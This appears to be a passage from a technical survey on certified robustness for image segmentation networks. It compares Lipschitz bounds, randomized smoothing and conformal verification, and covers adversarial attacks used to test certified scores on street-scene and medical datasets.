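Suppose one pixel's label depends only on the left half of an image and another pixel's label depends only on the right half, and each label flips only if its half changes by at least 0.2. Flipping both requires a total change of at least $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$, so an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can flip at most one. If both labels depend on the same half, a single change of 0.2 might flip both, so the certificate has to count both as lost.

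For a whole mask, a solver finds the division of the budget that leaves the fewest certified labels:

$$\min_{b,\,t} \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d w_d^{(n)} b_d \ge (1 - t_n)\,\eta^{(n)}, \qquad \sum_d b_d \le \epsilon^2$$

Here $b_d$ is the squared change to input value $d$. The variable $t_n$ is 1 if label $n$ stays certified and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_d^{(n)}$ measures how strongly input value $d$ affects label $n$, and $\eta^{(n)}$ is the weighted change that the label can withstand. With strict receptive fields, $w_d^{(n)}$ is zero for every input value outside label $n$'s field.

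The first tests used graphs rather than images. In Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, a classifier assigns a topic to each paper, and the attacker may delete attributes that describe the papers. Counting the labels separately gave an average certified radius of about 7 deletions, and the collective certificate raised it to about 352. The attacker had one budget for more than 2,000 papers. The method gives a gain only when each label depends on a limited part of the input, which here was the papers at most two links away.

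Segmentation networks often use most of the image to label each pixel, so strict receptive fields rarely help. Schuchardt and Wollschläger's team extended the method to networks in which distant regions still affect a pixel's label, but less than nearby ones do. Their method divides the image into a grid and labels each cell by running the network on noisy copies of the image, with little noise in that cell and more noise further away. The weights in the formula are small where the noise is strong.

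They tested this on Pascal-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. In one comparison, combining the labels' guarantees through the shared budget raised the largest budget with any certified pixels from 0.45 to 1.15. But a grid of 15 cells needs 15 times as many noisy images, and ordinary smoothing gave better results over most of the range when it could use the same number. Massena and colleagues cite a run time of 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes, which is too slow for use in a moving vehicle. They suggest future work could add information about receptive fields to the fast Lipschitz bound.

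Treating outputs jointly also helps in other tasks, such as verifying networks that locate several key points on an object. Some verifiers give each point its own error limit. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) instead puts joint limits on the errors of all the points, which avoids some of the pessimism of separate limits.

### The results on street scenes

On Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Massena and colleagues certified an average pixel accuracy of 81.8 percent at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3 percent at 0.17. Running the network and computing the certificate took about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, a method based on randomized smoothing, reached 83.1 and 84.8 percent with a different network but took about a minute per image.

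These percentages mean little until one translates the budget into visible change. A colour image of this size has $3 \times 1024^2$, or about 3.1 million, values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, a distance of 0.1 changes each value by

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3 \times 1024^2}} \times 255 \approx 0.014 \text{ grey levels}$$

An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so it cannot even record such a change. The attacker can also concentrate the budget on a few values:

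| Change to the image | Distance | Within a budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel changes by 25 grey levels | 0.098 | Yes |
| 650 colour values change by one grey level each | 0.100 | Yes |
| One white pixel turns black | 1.73 | No |
| Rounding all values to whole grey levels | about 2.0 | No |
| The whole image darkens by one grey level | 6.96 | No |

The certificate therefore covers every pattern of extremely small changes, but not ordinary sensor noise, a change in lighting, or even a single dead pixel in a white area. Rounding in the camera alone moves an image about 20 times as far as the budget allows. The true labels almost certainly stay the same at this distance, though, because erasing even a faint pedestrian of 40 pixels would take a far larger budget.

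When the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.17, its square grows by 0.0189 and the certified accuracy falls by about 4.5 percentage points, or 47,000 pixels. Each of these pixels therefore has a radius of only about 0.0006.

A certified accuracy of 81.8 percent leaves 18.2 percent of the pixels, some of which the network got wrong from the start. The results table doesn't list the clean accuracy, so a reader cannot separate these mistakes from the possible effect of an attack. The figures for the class "person" do include a clean score:

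| Budget | Certified IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

At the budget that leaves a certified accuracy of 81.8 percent, the guarantee for people is almost gone, because people cover few pixels and an attacker who targets only them can use the entire budget on those pixels. For a braking system, the guarantee for people matters much more than the overall accuracy. The bound is pessimistic, so the weak guarantee does not prove that an attack can hide the people, but the engineer has almost no assurance that none can.

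### The results on polyps

Massena and colleagues also tested a network that marks polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel, in images from an endoscope. Here the score is the false negative rate. For a fixed budget, they certify these rates:

| Budget | Certified false negative rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.768 |
| 0.3 | 0.871 |

For a fixed rate, they give a lower bound on the mean budget that an attacker needs:

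| Rate the attacker wants | Mean budget required |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.423 |
| 0.85 | 0.563 |
| 0.95 | 0.675 |

The two tables seem to disagree because they average different things over the images. One gives the average certified rate at a fixed budget, which already exceeds 0.70 at a budget of 0.2. The other gives the average budget needed to reach a rate of 0.70, which is 0.423. Suppose half the images lose the whole polyp at a budget of 0.1, and the other half lose 50 percent of it at 0.2 and 70 percent only at 0.8. The average rate at 0.2 is then 0.75, but the average budget for a rate of 0.70 is about 0.45. A mean budget of 0.423 is therefore no guarantee for any particular patient's image.

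A rate of 0.612 means that, averaged over the test images, at least 39 percent of the polyp's pixels remain marked under any change within the budget. If that held for every image, it might be enough for a clinician, who can still notice a partly marked polyp. But the average would be the same if an attack could remove all of the polyp's marking in 61 percent of the images and none of it in the rest. Individual images differ widely. In one example from Massena and colleagues, which uses a smaller version of the network, the rate is 0.01 on the clean image and at most 0.14 at a budget of 0.25.

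A more useful report would give the share of polyps of which at least a set part, say 30 percent, is certain to remain marked. It would also include the clean rate and a limit on false detections.

The small attack budget further limits the certificate's clinical value. These images measure 256 by 256 pixels, so a distance of 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.06 grey levels. The certificate does not cover the blur, bubbles and reflections that an endoscope regularly produces, so it is not evidence that the network copes with them.

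During an examination, the software can certify only stability. Massena and colleagues show how to compute the budget an attacker would need to change 90 percent of the pixels in a region that the network has marked as polyp. The network needs about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough to show this budget beside the marked region while the doctor is looking at it. A large budget would mean that tiny changes to the image cannot make the mark disappear. But a polyp that the network has missed has no marked region, so the software cannot compute a budget for it.

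## Reading guarantees that hold only with some probability

Randomized smoothing and conformal inference don't need the constrained networks that Lipschitz bounds rely on, but their guarantees hold only with some probability, and that probability can mean two different things.

Suppose a specification allows 1,000 alterations of an image, and exactly one of them erases a pedestrian. Consider two claims about this image:

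- With 99.9 percent confidence, no allowed alteration changes the labels.
- At least 99.9 percent of the allowed alterations leave the labels unchanged.

The first claim is false here because it covers all 1,000 alterations, including the bad one. The remaining 0.1 percent is the chance that the certifying procedure makes such a mistake. The second claim is true, and would be true even if the bad alteration changed every label in the image. Smoothing gives guarantees of the first kind, while the conformal method gives guarantees of the second kind that also have some chance of being wrong.

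### How SegCertify votes on a mask

Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev introduced SegCertify in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds random noise to the image many times and lets the network's outputs vote on each pixel. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half. For each image, the method then takes these steps:

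1. Run the network on a few noisy copies (10 for street scenes) and note the most common label at each pixel.
2. Run it on a larger number $n$ of fresh noisy copies, for example 100, and count the votes for that label.
3. For each pixel, calculate how likely so many votes would be if the label's true share were only $\tau$.
4. If this probability is small enough, certify the label. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no label for the pixel.

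The second step uses fresh noisy copies because reusing the votes from the first step as evidence would make a label that won by luck look stronger than it is. All pixels share the same noisy copies, so a larger mask does not by itself require more runs.

Without abstention, the certified distance for the mask would be the smallest distance at any pixel, and a single undecided pixel would leave the whole image without a certificate.

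#### The cost of a million tests

If each pixel's test may err with probability 0.001, a mask of a million pixels could contain 1,000 wrong certificates. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to limit the chance of any error in the whole mask to 0.001. It divides 0.001 by the number of pixels, so each test may err with a probability of one in a billion.

This makes the vote much stricter. With 100 noisy copies and a threshold of 0.75, a label needs the following number of votes:

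| Pixels tested together | Error allowed per pixel | Votes needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 98 |

Holm's correction is slightly less strict and equally valid. It first tests the pixel with the strongest evidence at a threshold of one in a billion. After each pixel passes, it divides the 0.001 by the number of pixels remaining, so the threshold gradually loosens. In a mask of a million pixels, 97 votes are enough once about 526,000 pixels have passed with 98 or more.

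A higher threshold needs more copies. At $\tau = 0.95$, 100 unanimous votes would occur by chance with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, which is too high to certify a single pixel. With a million pixels, each needs at least 405 unanimous votes. When Fischer, Baader and Vechev used 300 copies, certified accuracy declined gently up to a threshold of 0.92 and then collapsed, because even 300 unanimous votes were too few to certify any pixel.

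An engineer who can accept a few wrong certificates can use a variant that limits the chance of $k$ or more errors. In every version, the limit applies to each image separately. If the limit is 0.001 per image, the chance of at least one wrong certificate across 100 images can approach 10 percent.

#### What the certificate covers

Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If a label wins a share $p$ of the cloud around the original image, its share around an image at distance $d$ is at least

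$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. A label with more than half the votes beats all the others, so a pixel that passes the threshold keeps its winning label up to the distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

This radius is 0.17 in the 2-norm for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$. The guarantee covers every image within it, including any that an attacker chooses.

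The proof doesn't support the paper's slightly stronger theorem that the smoothed network *with abstention* gives the same output throughout the radius. A label with a share of 0.76 on the original image can drop to 0.53 at a distance of 0.16. It still has the majority, but its share is below the threshold of 0.75, so the network abstains. An attacker therefore cannot change a certified pixel's label from road to pedestrian, but may be able to make the network abstain on that pixel.

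The guarantee also concerns the smoothed network, meaning the vote over noisy copies, and not the original network. If a car certifies the vote but then drives on the original network's output for the clean image, the certificate does not apply to the labels the car uses. Using the vote costs time and accuracy, as these results for 100 Cityscapes images show:

| Network | Noise | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Time per image |
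|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 0.97 | 0.81 | – | 0.5 s |
| Trained with noise, no vote | – | – | 0.91 | 0.57 | – | 0.5 s |
| SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| SegCertify | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| SegCertify, image halved in size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |

Most of the loss comes from training the network to handle noise, and the vote adds little to that loss at the lower noise level. At the higher level, the full-size network fails. Shrinking the noisy image before segmenting it averages out much of the noise and restores most of the accuracy.

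The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A noise level of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels per value, while the certified distance of 0.17, spread over the image, is a tiny fraction of one grey level per value, as are the Lipschitz budgets.

### Counting abstentions as errors

A method that abstains on every difficult pixel can look very accurate on the rest. Suppose that a network abstains on 20 of 100 pixels and labels 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 95 percent on the pixels it labels and 76 percent on the whole mask. Massena and colleagues use the second figure, since a system that relies on the mask gets no help from a missing label:

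$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{pixels certified with the correct label}}{\text{all pixels}}$$

Under this rule, the result depends heavily on how many noisy copies the engineer can afford. These are their figures for SegCertify on Cityscapes, each with the noise level that worked best:

| Certified distance | Noisy copies | Noise | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 0.3 | 53.5% |
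| 0.10 | 80 | 0.2 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | 60 | 0.4 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | 120 | 0.2 | 84.8% |

The voting rule explains the jump in the last two rows. To certify a distance of 0.17 with a noise level of 0.2, the threshold must be 0.80. At that threshold, the chance of 60 unanimous votes occurring by luck is about two in a million. A million-pixel mask allows a chance of only one in a billion, so the method would abstain on every pixel. Raising the noise to 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.66, which 60 unanimous votes are enough to establish, but the network must recognise the street through twice as much noise. With 120 copies, the method can use the lower noise level. A certified accuracy of 38.9 percent therefore reflects the number of copies as much as the network's fragility.

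The two methods used different networks, so smoothing's better scores in the table don't show that it gives tighter bounds than the Lipschitz method. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to one Lipschitz-constrained network for photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give a higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz method.

Whether an abstention does as much harm as a wrong label depends on the rest of the system. If a planner treats every unlabeled pixel as an obstacle, abstaining on a pedestrian is safe, but abstaining on an empty road causes unnecessary braking. An evaluation for such a planner should count abstentions as missed road and false obstacles, not simply as errors.

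### Coarser labels in place of abstention

Many abstentions come from a vote split between related classes. If the model labels a pixel "car" in 55 of 100 noisy copies and "truck" in the other 45, SegCertify abstains, although every label is a type of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the label "vehicle" in such cases.

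AdaptiveCertify needs a hierarchy of classes, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It uses the first few noisy copies to measure the gap between the probabilities the network assigns to the top two classes at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level at which it tests the pixel. It then converts the votes from the fresh copies to that level and runs the same test as SegCertify, with the same radius. Combining votes can only strengthen the evidence, so with the same noisy copies AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than SegCertify.

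This changes the output property. For a pixel certified as "vehicle", an attacker may still be able to change the predicted label from "car" to "truck" without making the certificate false. The method also sets the level from the image it receives, so an altered image may get a finer or coarser label than the original. The two labels cannot contradict each other, though, because "vehicle" keeps more than half the votes within the radius, which leaves too few for "pedestrian".

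Certifying everything at the coarsest level would give a perfect but useless result, so Anani and colleagues score the labels by how specific they are. A correctly certified pixel earns

$$1 - \frac{\log G}{\log K}$$

where $K$ is the number of original classes and $G$ is the number that the certified label includes. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, "car" earns 1, a label that covers two classes earns 0.76, and one that covers six earns 0.39. Abstentions and wrong labels earn nothing. The average over all pixels is the certified information gain, or CIG, which equals certified accuracy if the method uses only the original classes.

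With 100 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.33, the results on 200 images from each dataset were:

| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, AdaptiveCertify | CIG, SegCertify | CIG, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 14% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ACDC (streets in bad conditions) | 27% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| PASCAL-Context | 31% | 26% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 28% | 18% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

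Abstentions fall by 4 to 10 percentage points, but CIG rises by only 0.02 because the coarser labels get at most partial credit. Both methods still abstain more often at borders between objects than elsewhere. In a test on 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify abstained on 19.3 percent of border pixels and 5.1 percent of other pixels, while AdaptiveCertify abstained on 13.7 percent and 3.7 percent.

CIG measures how specific a label is, not how useful it is for a given task. "Dynamic obstacle" scores low but may contain all the information a braking system needs. A label that merged road with pavement would score 0.76 but hide the distinction that matters most for steering. The hierarchy that Anani and colleagues use for street scenes avoids this by giving "road" no coarser class. An engineer building another hierarchy should group classes only if the vehicle reacts to them in the same way.

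### Covering most of the allowed images

The conformal method of Hashemi and colleagues uses the network without smoothing it. The user chooses a probability distribution over the input set, and the method draws altered images from that distribution. It uses these images to compute a range for every logit, and the ranges contain the network's output for most further draws.

The basic version works in four steps:

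1. Draw some altered images and run the network on them. For each logit $k$, record the average $c_k$ and the largest distance from it, $s_k$.
2. Draw $m$ new images, called the calibration set. Give each one a score, which is its largest deviation in any logit, measured in units of $s_k$:

$$R = \max_k \frac{|y_k - c_k|}{s_k}$$

3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top, $R_\ell$, as the limit.
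4. Give each logit the range $c_k \pm s_k R_\ell$.

A pixel's road logit might average 2.5 with a largest deviation of 0.4, and its pedestrian logit 1.0 with a largest deviation of 0.2. If a calibration image produces logits of 2.7 and 1.25, they differ from the averages by 0.5 and 1.25 times the largest deviations, so the image's score is the larger value, 1.25. If the limit is also 1.25, the road logit lies between 2.0 and 3.0 and the pedestrian logit between 0.75 and 1.25. These ranges don't overlap, so the method counts the pixel as robust.

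Each image has a single score, however many pixels it contains. If a new image's score is within the limit, all its logits are in their ranges at once, and every pixel that counts as robust keeps its label. The method therefore doesn't need to divide its error limit among a million pixels the way SegCertify does.

#### The two-level guarantee

Suppose the calibration set contains 459 images and the largest score is the limit. The limit is too low if it covers less than 99 percent of the distribution. For that to happen, all 459 draws must have landed among the lower 99 percent of scores, which has a probability of at most

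$$0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$$

So with 99 percent confidence, the limit covers at least 99 percent of new draws. The first figure is the confidence that the calibration set was not misleading, and the second is the share of draws covered. They are equal here only by choice. An engineer who repeated the calibration many times would get a limit that covers less than 99 percent of draws about once in 100 attempts.

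For a general choice of the $\ell$-th smallest score, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr[R_{\text{new}} \le R_\ell] > 1-\epsilon\,\big] > 1 - I_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\, m+1-\ell)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of draws whose scores may exceed the limit, and $I$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. If the limit is the largest score, $I$ is $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The inner probability is over new altered images, and the outer one is over the calibration set.

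Covering a larger share takes more draws. With the largest score as the limit and 99 percent confidence, 99.9 percent coverage takes 4,603 draws and 99.9999 percent takes about 4.6 million. Hashemi and colleagues mostly use 8,000 draws and the second-largest score, which gives 99.9 percent coverage with 99.7 percent confidence. Dropping the largest score keeps one extreme draw from widening every range.

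#### The surrogate and the clipping block

The basic version becomes loose when the output is large. For CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, the network produces about 8.3 million logits per image. One unusual logit sets an image's score, and the limit then widens the ranges of all the others. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* adds that the resulting box fits the shape of the outputs poorly in so many dimensions.

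Both of the group's papers reduce this problem with a surrogate, a simpler model $g$ whose reachable set is known. The conformal step then has to bound only the error $f - g$, where $f$ is the original network. Adding this error range to the surrogate's reachable set gives a set for $f$. For example, suppose a logit varies by 1 in either direction and the limit is 1.5. The basic version gives a range of ±1.5. If the surrogate covers the ±1 and its error is at most 0.05 in the first draws, the range is ±(1 + 1.5 × 0.05), or ±1.075.

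Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues use a small neural network or a linear model as the surrogate in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. A verifier can compute the reachable set of such a model. But a small model may approximate a network with millions of parameters poorly, and a larger error widens the ranges again.

The other paper replaces the small model with a *clipping block*. The method first forms the convex hull of the outputs from the first set of draws, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The surrogate runs the original network and then moves any output outside the hull to a nearest point in it. Its reachable set is the hull by construction, so the method doesn't need to analyse the network's layers. The error is the distance the clipping block moves the output, plus what a compression step loses. The compression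 reduces millions of logits to a few main directions of variation, because finding the nearest point would otherwise take too long.

The hull also records how logits vary together, but the final test still uses a separate range for each logit, so it can leave a pixel undecided even if its label never changes.

### The results on four datasets

Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to four large networks:

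| Dataset | Parameters | Calibration draws | Share covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (blood vessels in the eye) | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The first three rows use the clipping block and the last uses the basic version. The stated confidence for each row is 99.7 percent. It applies to each image separately, so one wrong guarantee in a test on 200 images would not be surprising.

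To see how loose the ranges are, they drew a million further alterations of one CamVid image, in which the attack darkened about 41,000 pixels. The observed logits spanned 53 percent of the width of the computed ranges. About three draws in a million fell outside the ranges, while the guarantee allows 1,000 in a million. The method was conservative in this case, but one image is little evidence about others.

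On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared their conformal method with two smoothing methods, SegCertify and AdaptiveCertify, at six settings with radii from 0.17 to 0.82. SegCertify abstained on 7 to 39 percent of the pixels and AdaptiveCertify on 5 to 28 percent, while the conformal method left 0.064 to 0.076 percent undecided. They take this as evidence that their method is less conservative, but note that the methods' guarantees differ.

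That difference probably accounts for most of the gap. SegCertify has to allow for the worst direction in which an image can change, whereas the conformal method only has to allow for randomly drawn directions. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values. If a logit responds roughly linearly to small changes, a random direction typically moves it $1/\sqrt{6{,}300{,}000}$, or about 1/2,500, as far as the worst direction does. Suppose the logit for road exceeds the logit for pedestrian by 1.0 at some pixel, and the worst image in the ball reduces this lead by 2.0. An attacker can flip the label, so SegCertify must abstain at that pixel. But a typical random draw shifts the lead by less than 0.001, so the conformal method can count the pixel as robust. The undecided share also hardly changed when the radius grew nearly fivefold, which suggests that the random draws had very little effect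 on the network.

### An attacker does not draw at random

A guarantee that covers 99 percent of draws allows any result on the other 1 percent. Suppose a lamp can dim by up to 10 percent, and the network labels everything as road once the dimming exceeds 9.95 percent. If the calibration draws are uniform over this range, only 0.5 percent of them exceed that threshold, so it is true that at least 99 percent of draws keep every label. But an attacker who controls the lamp can dim it by 10 percent, and the network will then label every pedestrian as road.

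With many parameters, the dangerous region can be far too small for sampling to find. The CamVid attack adjusts about 124,000 colour values. If each value is drawn independently and uniformly, the average darkening in a draw is almost exactly half of what the set allows, with a typical deviation of less than 0.1 percent of the allowed range. None of 8,000 draws would darken most of the pixels strongly. Yet the input set contains such images, and an attacker or an ordinary shadow could produce one. Raising the coverage from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent would not help, because the region's probability is still too small for sampling to reach.

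The term "robust pixel" is misleading here because, by definition, such a pixel keeps its label under *all* allowed perturbations, while the method shows only that it does so for nearly all draws. A robustness value from this method is therefore not a bound on what an attacker can do, and one should not compare it with a deterministic value without noting this difference.

Hashemi and colleagues defend the method on practical grounds. It works with any architecture and needs only the ability to run the network. Its running time depends mainly on the speed of the network and the number of draws, and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation. They accept that people often prefer deterministic guarantees, but deterministic tools run out of memory on networks of this size, so the realistic alternative was no formal guarantee. Their argument is sound if the real concern is random disturbance,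 but if the concern is an attacker, the lack of a better guarantee does not make this one suitable.

### Matching the guarantee to the threat

| Threat | Suitable guarantee | What the engineer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Share of draws | The draws resemble the camera's measured noise |
| Wear, such as a scratched lens | Share of draws for each stage of wear, or a proof over a few parameters | The stages or parameters cover the camera's service life |
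| An attacker who chooses the change | Worst case | The attacker stays inside the input set, and the system uses the network that the certificate covers |

A worst-case guarantee is stricter than necessary for sensor noise, which is not chosen to make the network fail. At present it would also cover too little, because one grey level of noise per value moves the image a distance of about 9.8, far beyond the largest SegCertify radius above, 0.82. The conformal method can easily handle noise of this size if the draws follow the camera's real noise and not a convenient uniform distribution. An approximate match is enough for a weaker claim. If no alteration is more than five times as likely in use as in the calibration, a failure share of at most 1 percent becomes at most 5 percent.

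The acceptable failure share also depends on how often the noise changes. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, each with new noise, a failure share of 0.1 percent on an unchanging scene would produce a bad picture about every 33 seconds on average. This might be acceptable for a planner that combines several pictures, but it might not be for one that brakes on a single picture.

Wear is harder because it changes the distribution. Mixing all stages of wear in one calibration set can hide a complete failure at one stage. If 1 percent of the draws represent a scratched lens, the network could fail on every one of them and still satisfy a 99 percent guarantee. Calibrating separately for each stage prevents this. If one or two numbers describe the wear, such as the strength of a blur, a deterministic proof may be able to cover every value in a range.

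In some guarantees, the random draws are whole scenes. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* uses conformal calibration to control prediction errors in autonomous navigation. This type of guarantee assumes that the scenes the system encounters resemble the calibration scenes, so moving the system to another city or replacing its camera requires new calibration data.

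Only the first kind of probability is acceptable against an attacker, and even that needs care. SegCertify's error limit of 0.001 refers to the method's own random noise, which the attacker normally cannot influence. But someone who can submit thousands of images and see the results may eventually get a wrong certificate by luck. If the software reuses the same noise and the attacker knows it, the attacker can search for an image on which the vote goes wrong. The engineer should therefore generate fresh, unpredictable noise for each image and choose an error limit that allows for the number of attempts. Dividing the limit by another 1,000 requires only modestly more noisy copies. At a threshold of 0.75, the minimum number of unanimous votes needed to certify a pixel in a million-pixel mask rises from 73 to 97.

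## Testing certified figures against attacks

A certified score can be low because the network is fragile or because the bound is loose, and the certificate alone isn't enough to tell which. Attacks help distinguish the two cases. If an attack finds an allowed image on which the network scores 85 percent, the true worst score can't be higher than 85 percent.

### A bracket around the true worst score

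Let $h_\epsilon(X,Y)$ be the true worst score on an image $X$ with reference mask $Y$, and let $\tilde X$ be any member of the input set. If the certificate is sound, then

$$\text{certificate} \;\le\; h_\epsilon(X,Y) \;\le\; h\big(f(\tilde X),\,Y\big)$$

Suppose the certificate guarantees 60 percent and the most damaging attack found so far leaves 85 percent. The certificate proves that a system needing 55 percent meets its requirement, while the attack is a counterexample for a system needing 90 percent. If a system needs 70 percent, the question stays open until someone finds a tighter bound or a stronger attack. Similarly, the certified budget is at most the smallest budget that allows a successful attack, which is at most the size of any successful change.

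An attacked score below the certified score means that something is wrong, so attacks are also an easy way to test certification software. In the earlier five-pixel example, Massena and colleagues' published formula certifies an accuracy of 80 percent up to a budget of 0.30. An attack of size 0.2 that lowered accuracy to 60 percent would expose the error. But the test can miss errors. If a faulty certificate gives 70 percent, the true worst score is 65 percent, and the strongest attack tried lowers the score only to 80 percent, the figures look consistent.

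### Figures that can't be compared

Both ends of the bracket must refer to the same network, input set, reference mask and score.

A mismatch in the input set is easy to overlook when two papers both call their limit $\epsilon$. Massena and colleagues certify 81.8 percent pixel accuracy on Cityscapes at a 2-norm distance of 0.1. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked a different Cityscapes network, letting each colour value change by up to a quarter of a grey level, and its accuracy fell to 62.9 percent. These figures would not conflict even if they came from the same network, because changing every colour value in a 1024 by 1024 pixel image by a quarter of a grey level moves the image a 2-norm distance of 1.74, about 17 times the certified limit.

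If one input set contains the other, certified figures and attack results can still be partly compared. A certificate for the larger set also covers the smaller one, and an attack found in the smaller set also counts against the larger one.

Similar networks can appear to differ greatly in robustness depending on which changes to the input an attack may make. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that alters only a small share of the pixels. Changing about 4 percent of them reduced a DeepLabV3 network's mIoU on Cityscapes from 71.0 to 42.8 percent. The network had been trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training, or training on attacked images. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Levente Halmosi, Bálint Mohos and Márk Jelasity let every colour value change by up to 8 grey levels, and a DeepLabV3 network trained with the same method fell from 64.0 to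 0.04 percent. Part of the difference may come from how the attacks search for changes, because the SegPAR attacker sees only the network's decisions and has a limited number of tries.

An attack can seem to contradict a correct certified figure when the two scores use different reference masks. In the earlier ten-pixel scene, a certified stability of 90 percent is compatible with an attacked accuracy of 70 percent, because the network had missed two pedestrian pixels before the attack.

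A certified score and an attack result must use the same measure, computed over the same pixels, to be comparable. In the Pascal VOC photographs, 74 percent of the pixels are background. One network that Halmosi and colleagues attacked kept 46 percent accuracy over all pixels but only 9 percent without the background. A certificate of 40 percent accuracy over all pixels would be consistent with both figures.

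A smoothing certificate covers the vote over noisy copies of an image, so the attack has to target that vote, and the certified and attacked figures must count abstentions the same way. A single attack cannot refute a probabilistic guarantee about 99 percent of random draws, because the attacked image may belong to the other 1 percent.

### What an attack program tries to achieve

An attack program also contains a definition of success. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, aim to mislabel as many pixels as possible within a fixed limit:

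$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{\text{number of wrong pixels in } f(x+\delta)}{\text{number of pixels}}$$

An attack can't use the number of wrong pixels to guide its search, because small changes to the image usually leave that number unchanged. It increases a loss instead, but a higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong pixels. Suppose there are two pixels and two classes, and each pixel has the usual loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If an attack pushes one pixel to $p = 0.001$ and leaves the other at 0.9, the total loss is about 7.0 and one pixel is wrong. If it pushes both to 0.3, the total loss is only about 2.4, but both pixels are wrong. An attack that maximises the unweighted loss can therefore keep raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong. SegPGD gives more weight to correctly classified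 pixels at first and evens out the weights towards the end.

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, fix the damage instead and look for the smallest change that causes it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to at least 99 percent of the labelled pixels being wrong}$$

On Cityscapes, the ALMA prox attack needed changes of less than one grey level per value on average for every network tested, including one trained with DDC-AT. Earlier attacks had needed larger changes, which made the networks look more robust.

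The first objective corresponds to the certified worst score and the second to the certified budget. Using one in place of the other gives misleading results. An attack that makes 98 percent of the pixels wrong fails by the second definition, which requires 99 percent, even though the mask is useless. Another attack may need a change of 10 grey levels to reach 99 percent. Scaling that change down to fit a limit of 8 gives an allowed image, but probably not the most damaging one.

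Neither objective targets mIoU. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use the fact that a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly. Averaging over the $K$ classes gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{correct pixels of class } k}{\text{all pixels of class } k}$$

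An attack can lower the right-hand side by weighting each pixel in inverse proportion to the size of its class, so that pixels of rare classes count for more. On one Pascal VOC network, with the attack limited to 12 grey levels, the unweighted version reduced accuracy to 31.5 percent and mIoU to 10.3. The weighted version reduced accuracy less, to 36.9 percent, but reduced mIoU further, to 6.7.

### How weak attacks overstated robustness

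Halmosi and colleagues suspected that weak tests had inflated the scores of published robust networks. They ran ten attacks on every image, each allowed to change pixel values by at most 8 grey levels, and kept the most successful result. The following figures give mIoU, averaged over images, for two DeepLabV3 networks on Cityscapes. The first was trained with DDC-AT, which uses equal parts clean and attacked images, and the second was trained only on attacked images.

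| Attack | DDC-AT | Trained only on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 33.4% |
| DAG, small steps | 45.3% | 33.5% |
| DAG, larger steps | 20.8% | 33.5% |
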